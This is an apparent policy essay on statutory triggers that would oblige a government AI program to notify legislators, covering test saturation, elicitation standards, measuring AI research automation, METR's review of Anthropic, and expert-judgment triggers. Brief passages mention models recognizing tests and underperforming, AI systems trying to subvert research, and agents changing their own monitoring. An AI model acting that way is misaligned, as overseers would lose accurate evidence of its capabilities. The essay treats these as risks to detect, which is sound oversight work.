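Claude Mythos Preview likewise saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and on reports from its own staff. Staff surveys are a weak substitute, as METR (2026) argued in reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report.

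Harder tests help for a while. METR and Epoch AI built one called MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. But according to METR, current agents can already do this for programs that would take a person weeks to recreate.

A statute can deal with saturation by treating any score above a test's reliable range as crossing the notification threshold. The program would then have to tell legislators that the test could no longer reliably measure its model, which they would probably want to know anyway. The program would also have a reason to pay for a harder test, because until one existed it would have to send a notice for every new model.

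### How a program could keep results low or late

The easiest method is weak elicitation, in which testers put little effort into the prompts, tools and tuning that bring out a model's best performance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

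Even a company that is trying to test well can make mistakes. Late in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities. An official who wanted a low score could get one by leaving such mistakes uncorrected.

A program could also test a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The refusals would lower the score, even if the program's own scientists used a version that doesn't refuse.

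A narrow choice of tests is harder for an outsider to spot. If Amazon had tested only chemical and biological planning, it would not have confirmed any material improvement. A program might get a similar result by choosing a laboratory trial over a written test, and it could defend the trial as more realistic.

Officials could delay results by testing only finished models, because a program can keep training a model for months while its staff use it every day. The program might also not test at all, and a missing score is not evidence that a model is weak. For example, as of August 2026, METR's published time horizons did not include Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

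Models can recognize some tests and underperform on them, so testers need to examine the models' written reasoning, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes for GPT-5.

### Schedules and minimum standards

A statute can remove most of the discretion over timing by requiring tests at fixed intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one possible template. METR assessed the most capable internal systems at four companies during a set month, whether or not the companies planned to release them, and designed the exercise to be repeated.

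If testing intervals were based on compute alone, a model could go months without a test. Suppose a program has to test whenever a model's training compute has quadrupled. On the cluster of 25,000 chips, going from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ operations takes about 35 days, but the next quadrupling takes about 139. Reinforcement learning could greatly improve the model in that time. Requiring a test at each quadrupling or every 30 days, whichever came first, would prevent such long waits.

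Trials with people cannot run monthly. METR suggests running them about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still accurate. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than a state program would spend on two days of computing with the example cluster, at $1.2 million a day ($2 per chip-hour). Finding skilled staff to run such a trial would be harder than paying for it. The proposal also assumes that developers can tighten safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which would not help if someone had already stolen the model.

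Minimum elicitation standards would help prevent tests from understating a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes several practices that a statute could require. Developers test a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions and work with the staff who trained the model to find the best setup. Some also treat their results as valid only for a limited period, because people often find better ways to use a model after its release. Anthropic runs its automated tests on several snapshots taken during training and reports the highest score.

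The most effective provision against delay would require a program with no valid test result by the due date to notify the committees as though the model had crossed the threshold, and to explain why the result was missing. Putting off a test would then bring the notice forward. The same rule should apply to tests that fall short of the elicitation standards, since otherwise a program could meet every deadline with tests designed to find nothing.

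### Classified tests and government testers

Public tests of weapons capability leave out the most dangerous topics. Gupta and colleagues' nuclear scenario, for instance, covered obtaining material and moving it across a border, but not designing a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum explains that legal and safety problems often force testers to use proxies. A government with its own weapons scientists can test the dangerous capabilities directly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024.

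Other government bodies already test frontier models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar arrangements and develops its own measurements, including an estimate of about 30 minutes for what GPT-6 Astra can do in mathematics without written reasoning. Both can draw on outside methods, since METR works with AISI and belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. METR has also published its software for running large-scale tests, which at least one government unit uses.

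CAISI could therefore probably run many of the tests a notice statute would require, but its agreements with companies give it no right to examine a model built by another agency. The statute would have to grant that access, along with clearances and secure computers. AISI could check a method or repeat an unclassified test, but it could receive a secret US model only if the executive branch, whose program was being tested, consented.

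Keeping a test secret does much less to prevent a model from being trained on the questions when the laboratory that trains the model also writes the test. A classified test is also easier to weaken unnoticed, because no outside researcher can point out that the questions have become easier or the passing score has changed. Congress could put the test and its threshold in a classified annex to the statute and require the program to send the committees any proposed change before using it. The notice could give the score, the interval and the conditions of the test without revealing any questions.

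## The automation of AI research as a trigger

AI research automation is the degree to which AI systems, rather than people, develop new AI systems. A program whose models do much of its research could cross every other trigger sooner than legislators had planned for. That is a reason to include research automation alongside tests for hacking or weapons work, even though it harms nobody by itself.

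Suppose a committee wants a year's warning before a program reaches some dangerous capability, which is about long enough to hold hearings and add a clause to the next annual defense bill. The drafter sets the trigger one year's progress below that capability, at the current pace of research. If AI then doubles that pace, the committee gets six months' warning, or three months' if AI quadruples it. The program also advances further during any delay. At double the old pace, it would make what used to be 148 days' worth of progress during the 74-day delay in the earlier example.

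CSET held a workshop on the automation of AI research in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed about whether automation would cause progress to accelerate or level off. They broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible, and that it could happen inside a company with few visible effects until the company's systems began operating outside it.

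Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if automation means AI research needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide which dangerous capabilities to develop. A legislature would also have fewer scientists to call as witnesses, and fewer who might come forward on their own.

### Four different quantities

People use "automation" to mean at least four different quantities, so a statute has to specify which one. For example, if a laboratory director told a committee that AI now does 90% of the work, the committee would still not know whether the laboratory's research had sped up.

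| Quantity | What it measures | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work | The fraction of code or tasks that AI does | AI writes 90% of the program's new code |
| Uplift | How many times more productive AI makes a researcher | Researchers are three times as productive |
| Acceleration | How many times faster capabilities improve than at an earlier rate | A capability index rises at twice its 2025 rate |
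| Absence of human direction | How well research would continue without people | Progress would slow by less than 25% if all technical staff left |

These measures can differ widely within the same laboratory. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Tom's Hardware. Yet in April the company had judged that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment of the company, reports that as late as October AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

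Uplift needs a further definition. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings. A fourfold uplift might mean that AI is as useful to a laboratory as having all its staff think, write and talk four times as fast. It might mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which is much less useful because four people seldom finish one investigation four times as quickly as one person. Or it might mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This third figure can be high simply because people now choose work that AI does well, including work they would not have done without it.

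In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of about fourfold in a company survey. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess was about 1.55-fold, using the strictest meaning of "productivity gain". A statute that required notice of a "threefold productivity gain" would have covered Anthropic's program based on the survey figure, but Redwood's figure would have put the program well below the threshold.

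The absence of human direction is easy to define but hard to test. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated when firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. No laboratory will run that experiment, but one could run a small version by leaving a few self-contained projects to AI agents for two weeks and comparing the results with those of similar staffed projects. Small projects may be easier to automate than the whole laboratory, so the result would be at best an early sign of full automation.

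### From faster tasks to faster researchers

Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of a researcher's work *k* times and doesn't affect the rest. The work then takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the time it used to, and the researcher's overall speedup is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If half of a ten-hour job is coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the five hours of coding shrink to half an hour and the job takes five and a half hours, a speedup of 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2. If AI instead made 80 percent of the work only three times as fast, the speedup would be 2.1. A trigger based on the most impressive single task, such as writing code ten times as fast, would therefore be a poor measure of the researcher's output.

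When part of their work takes less time, researchers do more of it, but the formula assumes that their mix of work stays the same. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses Anthropic's code to estimate how much this matters. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If research needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which extra code still helps when nothing else increases, but helps less and less:

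uplift = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the growth in code output and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. The result stays between roughly 2.75 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work.

Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code, and to about 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Researchers may also be writing code of little value because it has become easy or fun. Allowing for such problems, Kwa settles on about 2.5.

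A government laboratory could count its own code in the same way, but a trigger based on the count would be very easy to manipulate. A program could lower the count by having its agents write more compact code, or by keeping experimental code out of the system that counts it.

### How much uplift would double progress

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research estimates the effect in two steps. The speed of research depends on both labor and the compute available for experiments:

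research speed = uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress, by the post's estimate, and larger training runs for the other third. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, then

overall progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

Each quantity is a multiple of its value without AI. With no extra compute, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.1 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3, which makes research 2.5 times as fast.

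Kwa gives a lower figure, 3.5, but for doubling the speed of research alone. It comes from the same formula as Redwood Research's estimate, so the two don't conflict. Cotra uses a slightly different model, in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, and adds that as researchers speed up, they use up the easier discoveries sooner, so uplift has to keep rising just to sustain the faster pace.

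| Estimate | What doubles | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Speed of research | About 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | Overall progress | About 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research reads it | Overall progress | About 8 |
| Cotra, at the start | Overall progress | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months at the faster pace | Overall progress | Perhaps 10 |

Anthropic's own estimate in April was higher still. It wrote that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40-fold if its fourfold survey result is the right starting point. Redwood Research doubts this. By its formula, a 40-fold uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast as before. Anthropic may have meant something looser by "uplift" than Redwood's post does.

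Even the 5.3 depends heavily on the exponent on labor, which nobody has measured well. Redwood Research considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. The uplift needed to double progress would be 3.7 with the higher exponent and 21 with the lower one. A laboratory that reached a fivefold uplift might be progressing anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast as before. Congress shouldn't write any of these conversions into a statute, and if legislators care about acceleration, the program should measure it directly.

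Cotra's point about easy discoveries gives legislators a reason to watch uplift as well as acceleration. A program could stay at twice its old pace while its uplift from AI grew from fivefold to tenfold. A trigger based only on acceleration would then produce one notice at the beginning and none afterwards.

### What a program could log

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. They wrote mainly for companies, but a government laboratory already keeps many of the necessary records. The metrics that relate most directly to the extent of automation or the pace of progress are listed below, each with its likely weakness in a government program.

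| Metric | Where the data comes from | Can the program log it automatically? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for each activity | Job records | Yes, once someone defines the categories | Staff can relabel jobs |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Accounts | Yes | Buying a cluster raises it without any automation |
| Researchers' time on each activity | Time-tracking software | Yes, after installation | Intrudes on staff privacy |
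| Number of researchers | Personnel records | Yes | May leave out contractors |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Permission settings | Mostly | Approval may be a formality |
| Scores on AI research tasks | Scheduled tests | Yes, once the tests exist | Most tests cover software engineering |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Training records and tests | Partly | May require extra training runs |
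| Staff productivity and AI's role in major decisions | Surveys | No | People misjudge both |

No single metric is enough to show that AI research is being automated. For example, a program that spends $300 million a year on compute and $100 million on staff has a compute share of 75%. If it spends another $500 million on compute, the share rises to 89%, even if its models do no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together for this reason. A rising compute share would be stronger evidence of automation if the number of researchers was also falling and AI agents were using more of the computing time.

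The remaining metrics mostly concern oversight, such as how often reviewers miss defects in AI-written work and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting by companies, beginning with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the share of spending that goes to compute. The same list would suit a government program's reports to congressional committees. Companies could conceal their individual figures in an industry-wide total, but a lone government program could not, so the committees would probably have to receive its figures in classified form.

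Toner and colleagues also look for evidence in broad capability measures, benchmarks of research skill and signs from inside companies. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate for tracking automation, and found that most of the useful information came from patchy, voluntary releases. Voluntary arrangements can also end at any time. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety while METR's assessment was under way and before METR had reached a conclusion.

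#### Asking staff and running experiments

Surveys are easy to run but unreliable. Kwa recalls that in a METR study from early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Part of that error came from inexperience with the tools, which is less of a problem in a frontier laboratory. Still, METR (2026) treats its more recent survey of AI use only as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

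A controlled experiment would avoid relying on people's impressions. It would randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the times. But such experiments have become harder to run as AI has improved. Developers told METR (2026) that they kept some tasks out of such a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured benefit too small.

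A government laboratory might reduce this problem by ordering its staff to take part, but that would slow important work. Repeated tests of the models would be less disruptive. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A program could score such a test automatically, but the test measures engineering skill, not the ability to choose what to try next.

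### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether anyone can measure acceleration in a real laboratory comes from METR's work at Anthropic. METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, including scores for models Anthropic had not released. They did not test those models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

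The main measurement was Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR estimated that after October 2025 scores rose at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence that Anthropic redacted, and judged overall that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

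The interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. It covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

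The cause of the acceleration was even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative, subjective estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave the polls very little weight, though Cotra notes that the result is close to the tenfold uplift her own reasoning suggests.

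Outsiders would have had more trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Adding the newer internal models made that argument hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A secret state program might have no public models, so the certifier would need the score of every important internal model and the date on which most of the staff could start using it. METR used that date to place unreleased models on the timeline.

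The assessment shows that a small outside team can reach a useful judgment in less than three months. The team needed a great deal of cooperation, and the company it worked with had years of earlier models to compare with the new ones.

### Writing an acceleration threshold

An acceleration threshold is the ratio of a program's current rate of progress to a baseline rate, so the drafter has to define both carefully. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make its later acceleration look larger than it was. If a statute let a program choose its own reference period, the program could pick its fastest year and make any later acceleration look small.

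A moving reference period would be worse. Suppose the statute compared each year with the year before, and the program doubled its pace and then kept that pace. The ratio would be 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, even though the program was still moving twice as fast as when Congress passed the law.

A new program has no earlier rate of improvement to compare against. A laboratory that starts from nothing and copies published methods may improve very quickly without any help from AI, and that would trigger a notice. The statute could use the rate at which the best public models improved during a named period, such as 2024, as a fixed reference for every program. A laboratory that was merely catching up could say so in its notice.

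The result also depends on the method of analysis. To test for changes in the pace of AI progress, Epoch AI fits several shapes to the data, including a straight line, a line that bends at a point estimated from the data, and curves that steepen over time. A statute, or the guidance under it, could list a few methods in advance and require the program to report the results of each. Otherwise an official who had seen the data could choose an analysis that gave 1.1 over one that gave 2.9, and defend the choice on technical grounds.

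#### Whether AI has to be the cause

It would be a mistake for a notice statute to copy the condition in Anthropic's policy that AI plausibly be responsible for the acceleration. If a laboratory progresses 1.9 times as fast as before and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI's contribution alone would bring it to only about 1.7 times its earlier speed. A strict reading of "a doubling caused by AI" would leave plenty of room to argue that the duty to notify had not begun.

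In a more extreme example from Kwa, a company's compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Its research would then run about five times as fast as before, but AI labor alone would have contributed only a factor of two. Faster research leaves a legislature less time to act, whatever the cause, so the duty to notify should depend on the pace alone. The notice should still include the program's best account of the causes, since legislators may respond differently to a larger budget than to research that people no longer understand.

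### How soon a change becomes visible

A faster trend takes time to distinguish from a few good results. Suppose a program's index score has been rising by 15 points a year and the rate suddenly doubles to 30. The program finishes one model at that moment and another every month, and each score is accurate to within 3.5 points either way, roughly the precision Epoch AI achieved for Gemini 3 Pro. The certifier estimates the new rate from the new models alone, to avoid mistaking a one-time jump for a lasting change. The typical results would be:

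| Months since the change | 95% range for the acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 12 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

After three months, the certifier can't tell whether anything has changed. After four, it can tell that progress has sped up, but not that the rate has doubled. These are favorable conditions, because the certifier knows the old rate exactly, knows when the change happened and gets a new model every month. METR had about a year of data after October 2025, and its interval was still wider than the six-month interval in the table.

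In the four months it takes to see the change, the program makes as much progress as it would have made in eight months at the old rate. Certification takes even longer. After reviewing the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report, METR considered it plausible that models from July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5, 113 days after July 15.

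Requiring notice when the certifier cannot rule out a doubling of pace would be less helpful here than in weapons tests. With three months of data, the certifier couldn't rule out a doubling even in a program whose pace had not changed, because the uncertainty range would typically extend to about 2.3 times the original pace. It would be better to set a lower threshold. For example, a statute could require notice when the best estimate over at least six months reached 1.5 times the original pace. This would produce some false alarms, but legislators would learn of a gradual acceleration before the pace had doubled, though they would still learn of a sudden one months late.

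#### Faster measures and their definitions

A laboratory can calculate each day how much of its new code AI agents wrote and how much of its computing they used, so these measures have almost no detection lag. But the laboratory can change the results just as quickly by changing what it counts. A program could count code as human work whenever a person had reviewed it, or leave out code that agents wrote for their own use. Published figures for Claude's share of Anthropic's code also differ, even in news reports about the same Anthropic publication. One report put the share at more than 80%, and The Decoder's headline put it at over 90%.

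The share of code written by AI is also close to its ceiling. A state laboratory that bought the best commercial tools would cross a 90% threshold soon after opening, and legislators would receive no further notice as its agents moved from writing code to choosing experiments. A more useful measure would be AI's share of research decisions, such as the fraction of large experiments that AI systems proposed and the fraction they started without human approval.

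Regular disclosure makes redefinition easier to spot, as long as the program can't quietly change the data series. A statute could fix the definitions and require the program to report under both the old and new versions for a year after any revision. The quarterly reports that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would suit explanations and forecasts but would be slow for the numbers. If a report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, legislators may learn of a change about 120 days after it happened. The program could instead send the committees its automatic logs every month and explain them every quarter.

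The program will always know immediately when AI agents gain permission to act without human approval, because somebody has to authorize the change. Agents can start a large training run, alter the reward in reinforcement learning or change their own monitoring only if their permissions allow it. Chan and colleagues propose keeping lists of what AI may do with and without human review. A statute could require notice within days whenever a program removed human approval from any action on a short list. This would work like the notice of a waiver for an autonomous weapon. A signature or a changed setting would trigger it, so nobody would need to estimate a trend.

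A program could keep the approval step but make it a formality. A researcher who approves 400 experiments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, too little to understand most of them. The logs that record approvals also record how long each one took and how often the reviewer refused, so the statute could treat approvals below a minimum standard of review as though no person had given them.

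## The judgment of the program's own experts as a trigger

People who work with a new model every day often form a view of it well before anyone has enough scores to estimate a trend. A statute can make that view the trigger by describing the capability in words, naming the people whose opinion counts, and requiring notice when they conclude that the program has reached it.

### Four wordings

Suppose notice is required once AI systems can carry out most of the program's research without human direction. The most familiar wording would require notice within seven days of the Secretary of Energy "determining" that they can. A determination produces a dated document and makes one person answerable for it. But the seven-day period doesn't start unless the Secretary makes a determination.

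A statute could instead require notice when any one of several named people reaches that conclusion, without letting the others block it. These people might be the program's director and its heads of research, testing, safety and security. Alternatively, the statute could have the same five people vote and require notice only if a majority agrees.

A knowledge standard would require notice once the program's leaders "know or should know" of the capability. In law, people "should know" what a reasonable person in their position would have found out with ordinary care. A director who refused to read a test report, or who kept anyone from running the test, would still have to give notice. But someone has to decide afterwards what the director should have known, and an inspector general might take a year to do it, so the standard is better at discouraging willful ignorance than at getting a notice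 to Congress quickly.

All four wordings leave open how sure a person has to be. Someone who sees a 30% chance that the program has reached the capability doesn't "know" it, and would probably vote no. Yet in the earlier example, where a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, notice was worthwhile once that chance reached about 5%. The statute should state a probability, because most officials will otherwise assume they need to be fairly certain.

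### The case for asking insiders

The first reason for a judgment trigger is that insiders see a model before anyone else. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than its Mythos 5. Staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company intended the model for internal use only, so someone who followed its product releases might never have heard of it.

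People who see a model first may still not recognize what it means. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. The original warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

The argument also assumes that no set of metrics covers every danger. Model 2 gives some support for this. It scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, the score rose from 50.3% to 62.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give the model many general skills because it had a narrower purpose. Under a trigger based on the index,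 Model 2 would have counted as a routine update. Staff can report a strength that nobody chose to measure, whereas a drafter would have had to think of the researcher test in advance to base a trigger on it.

The remaining premise is that a program can't comply with a standard only on paper, as it can with a compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to follow the spirit of their own thresholds to some extent. He thinks that if a model obviously posed the risk a threshold was meant to capture, a company would treat the model as having crossed it, even if it technically had not.

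But he expects the same flexibility in the other direction. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he thinks the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would rather companies honored thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. An executive branch that could decide which crossings counted would have the same temptation, and the legislature would hear only about the ones that worried the executive.

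The three premises are therefore a good reason to require insiders to tell the legislature what they think, but a much weaker reason to let insiders decide whether the legislature is told anything.

### Why an official might not decide

An official who wants to avoid the consequences of a notice can order another round of tests rather than deny that the program has crossed a trigger. This postpones the question, and more testing is nearly always defensible.

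An executive can avoid a statutory trigger by declining to decide whether it has been met. Congress has long barred most US aid to a government whose military has deposed an elected leader. After Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration concluded that the law didn't require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and it declined to do so. The ban didn't take effect, even though its wording did not make the cutoff depend on a formal determination. Deleting the word "determines" from a notice statute would therefore not be enough. The statute would also have to set a deadline for deciding whether the trigger has been met and specify what happens if the executive misses it.

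Superiors can also influence an expert's answer without giving an improper order. A director might ask the head of testing whether she has considered other explanations, or suggest that she wait for the next model. She may then change her mind for good reasons, bad ones, or a mixture that she couldn't separate herself. Anthropic's record in 2026 includes a mild example.

### How Anthropic judged its own threshold

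#### The February survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assessed whether the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate research. The company's tests had mostly stopped being useful for this. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, slightly above the threshold of 0.6. If it had scored below 0.6, the company would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

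Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. It reported that none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities.

The company tracked the pace of progress separately from the survey's central question, partly by asking how much more computation an old model would have needed to match a new one. Its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

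METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey much less reassuring than the summary suggested. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, so an accurate summary would have reported 15 answers and one missing.

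METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It noted that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. Respondents could also read in the questionnaire that it was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

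The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. If a 5% chance is enough to justify notice, even a unanimous "unlikely" would give a legislature almost no help in deciding whether it should have been notified.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. A secret government program would have no public users, so its certifier would lack some of the evidence that made up for a weak survey here.

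#### From "not yet" to "met"

By August, Anthropic was instead judging whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress. Under the company's safety policy, a single model that could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost would also reach the same threshold, but Anthropic does not think it is close to building one.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report, covering events up to July 15 | Not reached, with less confidence than before |
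| October 26 | Original prospectus | Anthropic may identify an acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that the company had crossed by July 15 |
| November 9 | Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
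| November 10 | Second amendment | Met, because of what the company expects |

The public and private versions of the August report left different impressions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

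For a notice statute, the gap between those two versions matters more than whether the true figure was above or below 2. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see METR's unredacted findings and learn what the company's leaders really think, but a committee that had received only "not yet" would have had little reason to do so. The statute should require the program to send the estimate, its range and the experts' doubts along with the verdict.

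METR's review in November agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. It considered an earlier crossing plausible, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed in July. A statute that required notice of a plausible crossing would therefore have produced a notice in July, but a more-likely-than-not standard would not have, on the majority's view.

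Five days after METR's review, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing announced that the company had determined it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it explicitly contrasted with what the company had observed from current models. It also removed a line saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The determination came 118 days after July 15.

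Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus is written for investors, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in it. That liability may have encouraged Anthropic to be explicit, although faster progress could also appeal to potential investors. A government laboratory would have neither incentive unless the notice statute created one.

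### Observed and expected capability

Anthropic could make its determination before observing a doubling because its policy requires only that the company "observe or expect" one. If the policy had covered only observed capability, the company could have kept saying "not yet" until more results came in. If it had applied only to individual models, the November 9 report would have led to the opposite determination. A notice statute should likewise cover the whole program as well as each model, and its experts' expectations as well as their observations.

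A trigger based on what the program's experts expect can warn a legislature earlier than one based on benchmark results, which describe research that has already happened. The filing acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. An official who expects the program to cross a threshold in six months can give legislators time to hold a hearing before it does.

However, an outsider can't check a forecast as easily as a test result. Anthropic's filing doesn't identify the future models, specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or give a date. Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw. A committee that received a notice with so little detail would not know how soon to act.

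Forecasters can also expect progress to come later than it does. Mowshowitz points out that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's later estimate, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If capable outsiders can be this far off, a government needs to keep a trigger for observed capability in case forecasters fail to predict that a threshold will be crossed.

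The word "expect" also needs a time limit. A program whose purpose is to build AGI expects to cross every trigger eventually, so an unlimited expectation would require notice on its first day and give legislators no further information. A drafter could write:

> The program shall notify the committees within seven days after a named official finds at least a 25% chance that the program will reach the capability within 180 days, or at least a 5% chance that it has already done so.

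The percentages in this clause are illustrative. The forecast has the higher percentage because false alarms about the future would otherwise be very common, and because the official can reassess the following month.

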